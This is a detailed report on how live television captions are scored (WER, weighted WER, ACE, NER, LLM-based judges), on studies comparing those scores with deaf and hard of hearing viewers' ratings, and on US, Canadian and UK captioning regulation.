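Both versions score single sentences. To score a whole programme, Arroyo Chavez and colleagues averaged the scores of all its sentences, as the developers advised. If nine sentences in a ten-sentence programme are perfect and the tenth reverses a diagnosis, the programme's error score is only a tenth of that sentence's.

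People can also mark important words directly. In *A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2018) had annotators score how much each word in a set of conversations contributed to the meaning of the speaker's turn. The annotators agreed with one another at 0.89, and a model trained on their scores agreed with them at 0.84. An annotator can see at once that "not" matters, whereas ACE estimates a word's importance from how predictable it is in context.

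### Comparing meaning with language models

Newer metrics compare whole texts. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in its context, then matches it with the most similar word in the other text. SemDist turns each text into a single list of numbers and measures the distance between the two lists. Nobody assigns weights to individual errors in either metric. Human judgment comes in later, when researchers compare versions of a metric with people's choices and recommend the version that best matches them.

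Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with human judgment for English in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*. Of the metrics they tested, WER agreed least with human judgment and the best versions of SemDist agreed most, though no single language model worked best in every setting. They recommend character error rate, which counts wrong characters instead of wrong words, as a main measure that is easy to interpret and takes little computation, with SemDist alongside it.

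Researchers have also tested metrics on HATS, a French collection of transcript pairs in which people chose the better transcript. On pairs where everyone made the same choice, *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) reports that WER matched that choice 63% of the time and character error rate 77%. Ties may account for part of WER's poor result, since two transcripts often have the same number of wrong words. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked large language models to pick the better transcript, and the best of them matched the human choice 92% to 94% of the time.

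A language model can also judge whether an error changes the meaning. *Interactive ASR* (2026) compared a model's judgments with those of 23 lay annotators and 5 experts, who decided whether each of 120 outputs meant the same as the correct text. The model's judgments correlated with the average human judgment at 0.83, slightly above the experts' average of 0.81. The researchers used the model's initial predictions to choose a balanced set of examples, so the result may not hold for ordinary output. The test also doesn't fully measure usability, because a caption can keep the meaning and still go by too fast to read.

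### NER: trained assessors

Pablo Romero-Fresco and Juan Martínez designed the NER model to score respoken captions. In their slides for Romero-Fresco and Martinez (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Accuracy in Live Subtitling*, they required a model that would accept edited captions as accurate and would be useful in training as well as producing a percentage. The formula is:

NER score = (N − E − R) / N × 100

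N is the number of words in the captions. E is the weighted total of edition errors, which result from the captioner's decisions to cut or rephrase, and R is the weighted total of recognition errors. Romero-Fresco, Alonso Amigo and Alonso Bacigalupe (2024), in *The use of artificial intelligence in the assessment of live subtitling quality*, give the weights:

- a serious error, which gives the viewer false but believable information, costs 1;
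- a standard error, which causes confusion and loss of information, costs 0.5;
- a minor error, which does not affect comprehension, costs 0.25.

A cut that loses no information is a "correct edition" and costs nothing.

The missing "not" in the automatic caption is serious because "the tests were positive" is believable. "As Emma" is confusing, but most readers can work out "Leeds" from "leads". The table gives the penalty for each error under three metrics.

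| Error in the automatic caption | WER | Weighted WER | NER |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" missing | 1 | 0.137 | 1 |
| "as Emma" for "asthma" | 2 | 0.474 | 0.5 |
| "leads" for "Leeds" | 1 | 0.379 | 0.25 |
| Total | 4 | 0.99 | 1.75 |

The automatic caption has 40 words, so its NER score is (40 − 1.75) / 40, or 95.6%. In the respoken caption, the missing fillers and repeated "she can" are correct editions. Counting the loss of "in Leeds" as a minor error gives (30 − 0.25) / 30, or 99.2%. The usual pass mark is 98%, so only the respoken caption passes, although the automatic one did better under WER. A stricter assessor might call the missing city a standard error, but the respoken caption would still pass with 98.3%.

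The same reversal occurs with real captions. In the 70 television clips that Thompson and colleagues scored, the broadcast captions averaged a WER of 33.8% and the automatic captions 17.2%, yet the broadcast captions had the higher average NER score, 95.3 against 94.3. This is partly because NER assessors also deduct for punctuation errors and missing speaker labels, which WER doesn't count.

The weights also make four minor errors count as much as one serious error. A ten-minute bulletin of 1,500 words can lose 30 points and still score 98, the pass mark. It can therefore pass with 120 minor errors or with 30 serious ones, each a believable falsehood. Few real captions come near 30 serious errors, but the pass mark alone does not rule them out.

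### What assessors judge

NER assessors qualify through training. Romero-Fresco belongs to GALMA, a media accessibility research centre at the University of Vigo in Spain, which also trains and certifies respeakers. For the Gallaudet clips, two certified evaluators checked each other's work and agreed on every item. An assessor compares the captions with a transcript and the original video, and decides whether each difference loses information, confuses or misleads. The assessor has access to the soundtrack, and therefore has to imagine what the caption would convey to a viewer without it.

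Assessors sometimes disagree, which Romero-Fresco and colleagues attribute less to the rules than to different ideas of what live captions are. Some assessors treat captions as transcribed speech and accept a missing comma after "however". Others treat them as written language and deduct points for the omission, because elderly viewers and signers reading in their second or third language may need standard punctuation.

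This disagreement can change scores considerably. In *Speech-to-text Recognition for the Creation of Subtitles in Basque*, Tamayo and Ros-Abaurrea (2024) scored automatic captions of television news at 94.63 when they counted punctuation errors and 96.09 when they didn't. In *Fit for What Purpose?*, Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025) found that punctuation accounted for 65% of the errors in English captions from Lexi, AI-Media's automatic captioning service. Those captions averaged 99.03, but the average fell significantly when the researchers also counted wrongly identified speakers.

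### Costs and automatic NER scoring

Once a programme has a reference transcript, WER and the language-model metrics need no further human work. For ACE2, a person must match the caption sentences to the transcript before software does the rest, which is difficult if the captioner left out or paraphrased whole sentences. Weighted WER needs someone to classify the errors. NER is by far the most laborious, according to Thompson and colleagues, because trained people must match the texts, watch the video and weigh every discrepancy.

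Captioning companies have long asked for a way to automate that work. Romero-Fresco and colleagues developed NER Buddy, which uses a large language model to find and grade the errors. They began by trying 72 sets of written instructions on OpenAI's models. On 300 test examples, the best results matched the human grade for 71% of errors. The software then did badly on real broadcasts, because respeakers can condense as much as 40% of what they hear and it marked many of the omissions as errors. Part of the solution was to rename the categories, because the model could not distinguish "standard" from "serious" errors until the team called them "nonsensical information" and "misleading information".

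The team next fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to reproduce the scores that human NER experts had given to captions supplied by commercial broadcasters. The paper gives the size of this training set as 1,940 examples in one place and 900 in another. The training did not use viewers' ratings.

After fine-tuning, NER Buddy's average scores differed from the human averages by 0.05 to 0.25 points on samples of 40 to 100 minutes. The largest gap was on the sample that included respoken captions, which the software scored at 98.40 and the humans at 98.15. By comparison, human evaluators differed by about 0.1 points in the largest NER assessment to date. The software and the assessors could have close averages without marking the same errors, because a missed error can offset a false alarm. The software still scored a deliberate cut of 87 words of football-style play-by-play as multiple errors, although human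 assessors normally accept such cuts because viewers can see the action.

The experts' inconsistency was one of the main problems in training the software. Their marks in the original data followed the strict view of captions as written language. In early 2024 AI-Media asked the team to help draw up common criteria for its evaluators, and they settled on a compromise between the two views. The team also planned to train NER Buddy on the new criteria, which would give a captioning company some influence over the standard software uses to score its captions.

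## Do caption metrics agree with viewers' ratings?

Caption metrics agree fairly well with viewers' ratings of ordinary broadcast captions, but much less with their ratings of captions from speech recognition software. The metrics also don't measure delay, which affected ratings far more than whether the captions were broadcast or automatic. The evidence comes mainly from two studies at Gallaudet University. In 2024, Arroyo Chavez and colleagues compared four metrics with ratings from 71 people. In 2026, Thompson and colleagues compared three metrics with ratings from 216 people.

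### The 2024 study

Arroyo Chavez and colleagues began with a pilot in which 22 deaf or hard-of-hearing people watched 20 short television clips without sound. Sixteen clips had their original broadcast captions, including the delays. Professional transcribers at Rev.com captioned the other four from the recording. On a scale from 1 to 7, the broadcast captions averaged 3.09 and the Rev captions 5.28. Half the participants reported seeing errors in two of the four Rev clips, although the researchers had expected the Rev captions to score close to 7 because they were using them as the reference transcript.

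The main study had 54 DHH and 17 hearing participants. The researchers took 36 clips of 20 to 40 seconds from four programmes and gave each clip captions from three sources, the broadcaster, Rev.com and its competitor 3Play Media. They showed each set both as roll-up captions, which scroll upwards line by line as on live television, and as pop-on captions, which appear and disappear as complete blocks. This time they kept the sound on and removed as much of the broadcast delay as they could, so that late captions would not distort the ratings.

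For the broadcast captions, they calculated the Pearson correlation between each metric and the clips' average quality ratings. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Because all four metrics count errors, a good metric should have a strongly negative correlation with the ratings.

| Metric | Pop-on | Roll-up |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.36 | −0.44 |
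| Weighted WER | −0.41 | −0.52 |
| ACE | −0.41 | −0.44 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.53 |

The paper's abstract calls these correlations weak and its conclusion calls them weak to moderate, while Thompson and colleagues later described the four metrics as "increasingly strongly correlated" with ratings. By a common rule of thumb, a correlation of 0.1 is weak, 0.3 is moderate and 0.5 is strong, so most of the figures are moderate and ACE2's are strong. Only the pilot's correlations with ratings were weak, at −0.26 for WER and −0.15 for weighted WER. The pilot captions were late, and neither metric accounts for lateness. "Increasingly" is accurate for pop-on captions, but for roll-up captions ACE did no better than plain WER.

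The ratings were also noisy, which lowers every correlation in the table. Only about eight people rated each version of each clip. One CBS news clip averaged 3.00 in the pop-on style and 5.57 in the roll-up style, although the words were identical and style made no significant difference overall. Across the 36 clips, the average ratings for the two styles correlate at only 0.55, so even a perfect measure of caption quality would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.74, the square root of 0.55. Averaging each clip's ratings across the two styles removes some of the noise and gives correlations of −0.45 for WER and −0.66 for ACE2.

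Even so, the metrics can badly mispredict viewers' ratings of a particular clip. One clip from a local Fox station had a WER of 51.9% and average ratings of 5.38 and 4.57 in the two styles, while another from the same station had a WER of 22.2% but ratings of only 2.43 and 1.20. Weighting the errors by type hardly helped, since WER and weighted WER ranked the clips in nearly the same order (correlation 0.96).

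### Complaints about accurate captions

Rev.com and 3Play Media both claim 99% accuracy, and participants rated their captions significantly higher than the broadcast ones. But participants did not firmly reject complaints about them. After every four clips, they rated their agreement with six complaints, such as that the captions had too many errors or were too fast, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). None of the averages for the professional captions was significantly below 2. This is a mild result, because people often avoid extreme answers, and not firmly rejecting a complaint is different from agreeing with it.

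Arroyo Chavez and colleagues had four possible explanations for the pilot's disappointing ratings: viewers might associate scrolling captions with poor quality, have trouble reading English, miss the sound, or have seen unusually poor work from Rev.com. The main study supported none of them. Neither caption style nor the choice between the two companies significantly affected the quality ratings. DHH participants' scores on an English test correlated only weakly with their ratings, at 0.15 to 0.23, and the complaints continued when the sound was on.

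A simpler possibility is that some of the complaints were correct. At 170 words a minute, a 30-second clip contains 85 words, so captions that are 99% accurate will have about one error per clip. In the pilot, participants only had to say whether they had noticed any errors, so one would have been enough for a yes.

The researchers sorted participants' comments into three themes:

- **Errors.** Participants objected to wrong and missing words and to poor timing. Several said that captions were late or early even though the researchers had synchronized them, perhaps because the words in roll-up captions did not appear exactly as the speaker said them.
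- **Difficulty following.** Some captions went by too fast, competed with the action or left out context. One deaf viewer could not connect the captions with the pictures, because nothing in the text made clear that the voice-over was describing past events.
- **Appearance.** Participants disagreed about size, colour and style. Many complained that captions covered names or headlines, and one wanted to switch them off for a moment to see what was behind them.

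The four metrics count only wrong, missing and added words. The researchers had told participants to consider timing and speaker labels in their ratings, but removed the labels before calculating the scores. The metrics therefore could not fully match the ratings.

Viewers' expectations also influence their ratings. One deaf participant noticed mistakes but thought the captions were "all good", because live television couldn't be expected to do better. Someone used to better captions might have given the same clip a lower rating.

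### The 2026 study

Thompson and colleagues recorded 70 clips of live news, finance, sports, talk shows and competitions, none longer than two minutes. They prepared four versions of each clip. Two had the broadcaster's captions, one with the original delay and one synchronized with the sound. The other two had captions from AppTek, a company that supplies speech recognition to American broadcasters, one synchronized and one delayed by two seconds.

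Each participant watched 16 different clips, four in each version. After every clip, they rated the captions' quality and how much they had understood, both from 1 to 7. Of the 216 participants, 86 took the survey a second time with new clips, for a total of 4,832 rated viewings. The sample included 28 hearing people who use captions.

| Captions | Delay | Quality | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
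| Broadcast | None | 5.09 | 5.65 |
| Automatic | None | 5.20 | 5.70 |
| Broadcast | As recorded, average 8.5 seconds | 3.66 | 4.74 |
| Automatic | 2 seconds | 4.81 | 5.49 |

When the captions were synchronized, viewers rated the two sources almost the same, and the small difference could be due to chance. When the captions were delayed, viewers rated the quality of the automatic ones more than a point higher.

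### The effect of delay

Delay lowered ratings by 1.43 points for the broadcast captions and 0.39 for the automatic ones. The drop per second of delay was similar, at about 0.17 points for broadcast captions and 0.20 for automatic ones, so the broadcast captions seem to have lost more simply because they were later. Among the broadcast clips, longer delays also went with bigger drops in ratings (a correlation of −0.55). The study does not establish whether a short enough delay would be harmless, since all the delayed automatic captions were about two seconds late.

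The comparison probably favours the automatic captions. The broadcast captions were delayed by transmission from the captioner to the viewer's receiver, whereas the researchers simply shifted the automatic captions by two seconds. On a real channel, automatic captions would pass through much of the same transmission system and might well arrive later than that.

British broadcasters faced the same problem years earlier. About Access' *Slow subtitles make viewing experience 'unpleasant'* describes the first samples of live subtitles that Ofcom required from them. The news subtitles averaged more than 98% accuracy, the level external reviewers considered acceptable. But subtitles across the samples were 5.6 seconds late on average, although the guideline maximum was three seconds, and some were as much as 24 seconds late. A programme could therefore meet the accuracy standard even if viewers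 found its subtitles hard to use.

Delay matters so much partly because many caption users are also listening. In *Understanding the Diverse Needs of Subtitle Users*, BBC researchers Armstrong, Brown and colleagues report from audience surveys that about 90% of subtitle users have the sound on. Late text is little help to the interviewees who could recognize a spoken word only if they read it at the same time, or to those who glanced at the text to check what they thought they had heard.

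Cochlear implant users gave similar reasons in *Preferences and Listening Efficiency of Adults With Cochlear Implants During Online Communication*. Of 50 users, 46 preferred captions for a recorded video call with poor sound and picture. Several added that captions helped only if they were accurate and synchronized, and at least one chose to go without them because the text was sometimes out of sync with the speech.

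Broadcasters can remove the subtitle delay when a presenter is reading from a script. Armstrong and colleagues describe how British news programmes began to synchronize subtitles using the data that drives the presenter's autocue, which also made the subtitles more accurate. This doesn't work for live interviews. Broadcasters could instead delay the whole programme. Ofcom's *Measuring the quality of live subtitling* reports that respondents to a consultation suggested that a pause of 30 seconds or less would give subtitlers time to synchronize the text, correct it and show it in blocks. Broadcasters strongly opposed the idea, citing viewers' trust, technical complexity and competition from other media. Ofcom pointed out that some of them already accepted short delays to catch obscenities.

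### How closely the metrics followed the ratings

To test the metrics, Thompson and colleagues used only the synchronized versions. NER's correlations are positive because a higher NER score is better.

| Metric | Broadcast captions | Automatic captions |
|---|---|---|
| WER | −0.69 | −0.39 |
| ACE2 | −0.63 | −0.29 |
| NER | 0.65 | 0.38 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in ratings that a metric accounts for. WER accounts for 47% of the variation between broadcast clips but only 15% between automatic ones.

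Nobody had compared NER with viewers' ratings before. The researchers were surprised that it did no better than WER, since NER also counts punctuation, sounds and speaker labels. They suggest checking whether the American version of NER, which follows captioning guidelines from 2008, still matches what viewers want. With 70 clips, the differences between the three metrics are too small to support firm conclusions. But for predicting average ratings of broadcast captions, these results give no reason to pay trained assessors when software can calculate WER.

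WER agreed with viewers' ratings much better here than in 2024. Thompson and colleagues put this down to their larger sample. About 17 people rated each version of each clip, roughly twice as many as before. The noise in the earlier ratings supports that explanation.

The weaker correlations for automatic captions could have a purely statistical cause. When most clips have similar error rates, a metric has little to distinguish them by, and the correlation falls even if the metric is sound. Of the 70 broadcast versions, 43 had a WER above 30%, compared with only six of the automatic versions. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would have been if the automatic scores had been as spread out as the broadcast scores:

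r′ = r · u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Here r is the size of the correlation for automatic captions, and u is the standard deviation of the broadcast scores divided by that of the automatic scores. For WER, u is 18.0/12.7, or 1.42.

| Metric | Automatic | Automatic, corrected | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| ACE2 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| NER | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The narrower range explains part of the drop for WER and ACE2, and the remaining gap for WER is small enough to be chance. Range explains none of the drop for NER, because the automatic captions had the wider spread of NER scores. The correction assumes that ratings fall in a straight line as errors rise, so the adjusted figures are estimates.

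The German focus groups found captions with error rates of about 2% and 5% easier to understand than those with 10% and 15%, which also suggests that WER can distinguish good automatic captions from bad ones when the difference is large. Kuhn and colleagues found no significant difference between 2% and 5%, or between 10% and 15%, but with 24 raters they could easily have missed a small one.

### Ranking captions from different sources

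A metric can rank captions correctly within each source and still go wrong when someone compares the sources. Suppose viewers rate four captions like this:

| Caption | WER | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast A | 20% | 5.8 |
| Broadcast B | 40% | 4.8 |
| Automatic C | 10% | 5.8 |
| Automatic D | 30% | 4.2 |

WER correctly puts A ahead of B and C ahead of D. But it also puts D ahead of B, although viewers prefer B, and it puts C well ahead of A, although viewers like them equally.

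This can happen because people and software make different kinds of errors. In the Gallaudet clips, the NER evaluators found that whole missing passages were among the most common errors in the broadcast captions. The automatic captions more often had wrong punctuation, no speaker labels or misspelled names. A captioner's harmless cuts can raise the WER more than a software error that changes the meaning, as in the example of the hospital doctor.

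Organisations representing deaf and hard of hearing people in the United States have asked for technology-neutral metrics, which are equally valid whether captions were made by a person or by software. Thompson and colleagues set two conditions for neutrality. The metric must not favour one source over the other when viewers see no difference, and it must separate good captions from bad equally well in both. The correlations already count against the three metrics on the second condition. For the first, the researchers compared the two synchronized versions of each clip and expressed the average gap in standard deviations:

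| Measure | Gap | Higher-scoring source |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers' quality ratings | 0.13 | Automatic (not significant) |
| WER | 0.86 | Automatic |
| ACE2 | 0.46 | Automatic |
| NER | 0.25 | Broadcast |

Whether automatic captions score better than captioners' work often depends on the metric. The automatic captions score better in 53 of the 70 clips on WER, but in only 27 on NER. The two metrics give opposite results in 26 clips, and in all of these the automatic captions do better on WER. A company selling automatic captions could cite the WER results, while one employing captioners could cite the NER results from the same clips.

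The evidence of bias is strongest for WER. The 95% confidence interval for NER's bias toward broadcast captions, 0.01 to 0.48, barely excludes zero. That bias also runs against an earlier warning from researchers who used NER, quoted by Arroyo Chavez and colleagues, that automatic captions could reach the usual pass mark of 98 and still give viewers an experience "significantly worse than that of human captions". The 2026 viewers liked the automatic captions at least as much as the broadcast ones, even though only four of the 70 automatic versions reached the pass mark, compared with 11 of the broadcast versions. Better software may explain some of the change.

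Nobody outside the broadcasters knows how they made their captions. Thompson and colleagues think that people produced most of them, but software may have produced some, and the transmission system may have added errors. The study therefore compares captions from two sources, and only roughly compares people with machines. All the automatic captions came from one company, and another supplier's might show a larger or smaller gap. But a neutral metric would have to work for every supplier, so one clear failure is enough to show that a metric isn't neutral. This reasoning holds only if viewers' ratings are a fair standard of quality.

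For now, a broadcaster can use WER more safely to monitor one supplier over time than to choose between a human service and an automatic one. Thompson and colleagues also warn of value capture, in which a metric that regulators adopt becomes a goal in itself.

### Differences between viewers

Deaf, hard of hearing and hearing participants gave similar ratings overall but reacted differently to delay. Hard of hearing participants rated the late broadcast captions two points lower than the same captions in sync, and hearing participants also seemed to mind delay more than deaf participants did. This is probably because hard of hearing and hearing participants were more likely to listen while they read. These two groups also had a somewhat stronger preference for automatic captions.

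The sample underrepresented hard of hearing people, so the average penalty for delay is probably too low. A delay limit that suits a mostly deaf panel could be too long for hard of hearing viewers.

The researchers expected participants under 35 to rate automatic captions more generously because they had grown up with them on YouTube. When the captions were synchronized, younger participants did favour the automatic versions more than older participants did. The age difference was smaller when the captions were late, and age alone had no significant effect on ratings. These comparisons were exploratory and included only 59 participants under 35, so they need repeating.

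Few participants in either the 2024 or the 2026 study found written English difficult. In the 2024 study, 53 of the 54 DHH participants rated their English reading as high or very high. In the 2026 study, 77% of participants also had at least a bachelor's degree. Confident readers can often guess the right word from a wrong one, so errors may harm other readers more than these ratings suggest.

The correlations are also with average ratings, which hide a good deal of disagreement among viewers. For many clips in the 2026 study, individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 points on the seven-point scale. Even a metric that predicted the average perfectly would often mispredict a particular viewer's rating.

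### Ratings and comprehension

Viewers' ratings are an imperfect standard because viewers can't report errors they don't notice, such as "15%" in place of "50%". Thompson and colleagues asked viewers about their understanding but did not test it, partly because a focus group had advised against more than two questions per clip. Ratings of quality and self-reported understanding correlated at 0.72, but this doesn't show that either matches what viewers learned. Participants could also replay each clip as often as they liked, unlike viewers of an ordinary live broadcast.

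The researchers argue that viewers' experience should come first. That is a good reason to take complaints about delay seriously, since viewers can see that captions are late, but it is less convincing for errors of fact. NER assessors scored the automatic captions below the broadcast ones, while viewers did not. The assessors may have been too strict about punctuation and labels, or they may have heard mistakes that viewers had no way of noticing.

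Viewers who complain about fast captions may still understand them, perhaps with more effort. In *Viewers can keep up with fast subtitles*, researchers showed English, Polish and Spanish speakers subtitles at 12, 16 and 20 characters a second. Average comprehension scores were between 79% and 81% at all three speeds. Asking viewers about the facts in each of the 70 Gallaudet clips would show whether they had missed errors that the assessors caught.

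## Who decides whether captions are good enough?

Broadcasters largely judge the quality of their own captions, even where a regulator sets the standard. The table compares the rules for live English-language television in three countries as of late 2026. Only Canada requires a minimum accuracy score.

| | United States | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Criteria without a number | NER score of at least 98 | Criteria without a number |
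| Delay | No limit in seconds | Average of at most 6 seconds per programme | Recommended average of at most 4.5 seconds across all live programmes |
| Who assesses captions | Programme suppliers certify their own | Certified evaluators score programmes that the broadcaster chooses | Broadcasters monitor their own; the regulator judges problem cases |
| If captions fall short | Viewers can complain to the distributor or the regulator | Repeated failure may bring extra requirements | Poor subtitles do not count towards quotas |

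### Criteria without a score in the United States

The FCC's 2014 rules require captions to be accurate, synchronized, complete and well placed, but they set no numerical limits on errors or delay. When a deaf viewer complains about a local station's captions, neither the viewer nor the station has a figure to cite.

In August 2026 the FCC changed how companies certify their captions but kept these quality requirements. Until the change takes effect, distributors such as cable operators must use "best efforts" to collect a certificate of caption quality from each company whose programmes they carry. Afterwards, those companies will file their certificates directly with the FCC, and a cable network will be able to certify everything it shows. A company certifies either that its captions meet the quality standards or that it follows a set of best practices, and it does not have to report a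 score.

### How Canada adopted NER

Canada's first accuracy rule, from 2012, required live English captions to match 95% of the spoken words. Any word that differed counted as an error, however harmless. In 2014 the main English-language broadcasters told the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), that reaching 95% was impossible for many live programmes and that every English-language broadcaster was breaking its licence conditions. According to CRTC (2015), they also complained that the calculation was burdensome and did not truly measure quality.

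The broadcasters met an alliance of caption users' groups in December 2015. According to CAD-ASC's *Live Captioning Research Project Final Report* (2024), they agreed to evaluate NER, in which trained assessors weight errors by severity. CRTC (2016) suspended the old requirement while the two sides ran a trial. At first the trial's evaluators had only three hours of training, and their scores were inconsistent. Their scores became more consistent after NER's designer, Pablo Romero-Fresco, trained and certified them.

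The CRTC's *English-language closed captioning mandatory quality standards relating to the accuracy rate* (2019) sets the current rule. Since March 2020, live English captions have had to score at least 98, with exceptions for isolated equipment failures and human errors. One captioning company had asked for 99. Independent local stations had asked for 97 for the first four years, partly because captions from speech recognition software might not reach 98. The CRTC refused both requests. It defended 98 as the internationally adopted standard and cited no research on what score viewers need.

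Each broadcaster must have two live programmes scored every month, including a news programme if it shows news. Evaluators score ten minutes of each programme, or about four hours of a broadcaster's captions a year. The Captioning Group, a captioning company, warned that broadcasters could submit their best programmes and proposed random selection. The CRTC let broadcasters keep choosing because nobody had reported problems with this under the old rule. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a broadcaster that picks its best programmes has no reason to report it.

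Caption users have some say in the scoring. The CRTC assigned oversight of certification to an industry standards body, the Canadian Broadcast Standards Council. The council proposed a five-member advisory panel with two seats for caption users' nominees. A separate project had funding to train deaf and hard of hearing people, and the children of deaf parents, as evaluators. The users' groups warned that they had struggled to take part in earlier meetings when they could not afford to travel, and the CRTC left the new panel to resolve the problem.

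Scoring below 98 has mild consequences. Broadcasters file an annual report with their scores, the videos and an account of their efforts to improve. After repeated failures, the CRTC may consider further requirements, such as more monitoring. The working group that ran the trial, which included broadcasters and users' groups, wanted a report on the remedy for every programme below that score, but the CRTC thought this unnecessary.

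The CRTC has not extended the pass mark to streaming. Its *Regulatory policy for closed captioning provided by online streaming undertakings* (2026) requires services to caption all new original programmes within a year, and captions for the prerecorded ones must be 100% accurate. The policy sets no accuracy rate for live programmes, because the parties disagreed about how to measure accuracy and the CRTC had too little evidence to justify the television standard. One objection was that nobody outside Canada uses the Canadian version of NER.

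### Why the UK has no pass mark

Thompson and colleagues list the UK among the countries whose regulators have adopted NER, but Ofcom has not made any NER score compulsory. In 2013 it announced a measurement exercise, which produced four reports. Broadcasters or their contractors measured samples of their own live subtitles, and the University of Roehampton, where a team had created NER, checked the results. The first report covered 60 ten-minute clips from five broadcasters, about 103,000 words in all. Ofcom planned to consider changing the rules once the exercise ended in 2015.

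In the review that led to Ofcom's *Ensuring the quality of TV and on-demand services* (2024), GALMA, the research centre that Romero-Fresco leads, asked for a minimum NER score of 98 for live subtitles. Ofcom declined, saying it lacked evidence about what accuracy British broadcasters could achieve and measure. Its guidelines ask broadcasters only to consider using quantitative models alongside viewers' feedback. If a complaint suggests that subtitles are inadequate, Ofcom looks at their accuracy, timing, readability, presentation and description of sounds, and decides case by case. The BBC argued that user testing should verify any measure of quality.

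Ofcom did set a figure for delay in the same review, but it relaxed the recommendation from a maximum of three seconds to an average of no more than 4.5. It reasoned that an unrealistic target would not encourage improvement, and that 4.5 seconds matched the best results of some broadcasters. The National Association of Deafened People wanted to keep three seconds, while Sky thought 4.5 to 6.5 more realistic. Ofcom thus based its figure mainly on what broadcasters could manage.

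In May 2026, Ofcom (2026) proposed similar rules for streaming services with more than 500,000 monthly users in the UK. The draft code would require subtitles on 20% of programme hours at first, rising in steps to 80%, or 90% for the BBC. It contains no accuracy score, but services would have to report each year on the quality of their subtitles and, according to Ofcom's *Plain English Summary* (2026), explain how they assessed whether people could use them. The consultation closed in August. Ofcom plans to publish the final code in the third quarter of 2026/27, and it would take effect a year later, according to *Two significant Ofcom consultation documents published* by the law firm Wiggin.

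### The American dispute over automatic captions

In July 2019 a group of American consumer organisations petitioned the FCC for stricter live captioning standards. They included Telecommunications for the Deaf and Hard of Hearing, Inc. (TDI), the National Association of the Deaf and the Hearing Loss Association of America. According to TDI, viewers routinely reported serious problems with the accuracy, timing, completeness and placement of live captions, including on local news, sports and weather. The legal alert *FCC Seeks Comment on Petition Filed Pertaining To Live Closed Captioning* (2019) explains that the groups asked the FCC to investigate how companies caption live television and then develop rules.

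The petitioners wanted guidance on speech recognition, which they thought could improve captions. They also asked for "objective, technology-neutral metrics", as Next TV's *Broadcast, Cable Seek FCC Extension of Closed Captioning Comments* reports.

Broadcasters say automatic captions have an error rate no higher than that of human captions. The 2026 Gallaudet study supports them on WER, but WER is biased towards automatic captions. Viewers' ratings are better evidence for the broadcasters, because viewers rated both kinds about the same when the captions were in sync.

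The consumer groups can cite years of complaints and older studies. Thompson and colleagues cite evaluations of selected American broadcasts in which human captions averaged more than 98 on NER, while automatic captions generally scored below that. The broadcast captions in their own clips averaged only 95.3. This fits the complaint that live captions have got worse, but it could also be due to which channels they recorded. None of the clips were captioned by VITAC, a company with a strong reputation.

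Software has also improved since 2019. The automatic service that Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen tested scored well above the usual pass mark, and Thompson and colleagues wonder whether some of the hostility to automatic captions is left over from earlier versions. The recent evidence favours the broadcasters on the wording of captions, provided that viewers can detect the errors. The consumer groups have the stronger case on delay and on the need for a neutral metric.

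Romero-Fresco and two colleagues responded to the petition in 2019 by proposing NER as the American standard. The FCC has not adopted it. One of the three, Christine Ales, later helped lead the NER scoring of the Gallaudet clips. NER predicted viewers' ratings no better than WER did, and Ales's role makes it hard to blame that result on evaluators who were unfamiliar with the method or hostile to it.

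### Rules for web video

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines leave much to the publisher's judgment. They require captions on prerecorded video but set no accuracy score. WebAIM notes that the law also requires captions for many videos. Publishers also have to decide whether to keep filler words, how many lines to show at once, how long to make each line and how long to keep each caption on screen.

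A university that posts a recorded lecture could therefore edit the lecturer's false starts out of the captions or keep them all, and claim to follow the guidelines either way. WebAIM recommends that publishers check captions in the player their audience will use, whether a person or software produced them. It has seen captions sold as professional work that were worse than automatic ones. Students who rely on the lecture captions depend on the university to do this check.

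### What a number makes possible

A numerical standard makes it easier to hold a broadcaster to account. Canada's 95% rule was badly designed, but it was clear enough that broadcasters had to admit they were all failing it. That admission led to talks with caption users and eventually to a better test. American broadcasters could be doing just as badly and no one could prove it, because the FCC's criteria leave room to argue about what counts as accurate.

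If every station published a monthly score for randomly chosen programmes, viewers could also see whether one station was consistently worse than its rivals, and a station could write a minimum score into its contract with a captioning company. Scores would be less reliable for comparing human captions with automatic ones, because none of the metrics in the Gallaudet study was neutral between them.

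Enforcement also becomes simpler. If a station's news captions score 95 for six months, a Canadian official can establish that they fall short, while an American official first has to argue what "accurate" means. But the Canadian official still has to act on the result, and a broadcaster may see little risk in missing a target if the likely consequence is more monitoring.

### Goodhart's law: gaining accuracy by adding delay

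The main practical objection is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Suppose the captions for a live chat show arrive three seconds late and have a NER score of 97.6. To reach 98, the captioning company has a second person check each line before release. This raises the score to 98.2 but doubles the delay to six seconds.

The show now meets both Canadian limits, but viewers may like its captions less. In the Gallaudet study, ratings of broadcast captions fell by about 0.17 points on a seven-point scale for each second of delay, so three extra seconds would lower the rating by about half a point. The change is an improvement only if viewers value the corrections more than that. They might well do so in a news bulletin if the checker restored a missing "not", but perhaps not in a chat show, where the checker may mostly be fixing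 commas. Ofcom's guidelines accept longer delays for important information. NER does not measure delay, so the company cannot tell from the higher score whether the corrections justify the extra seconds.

Something similar happened under Canada's old verbatim rule. The working group reported that captioners who tried to caption every word fell far behind, then dropped long passages to catch up. Viewers got late captions with gaps, and the gaps lowered the accuracy score that the rule was meant to raise.

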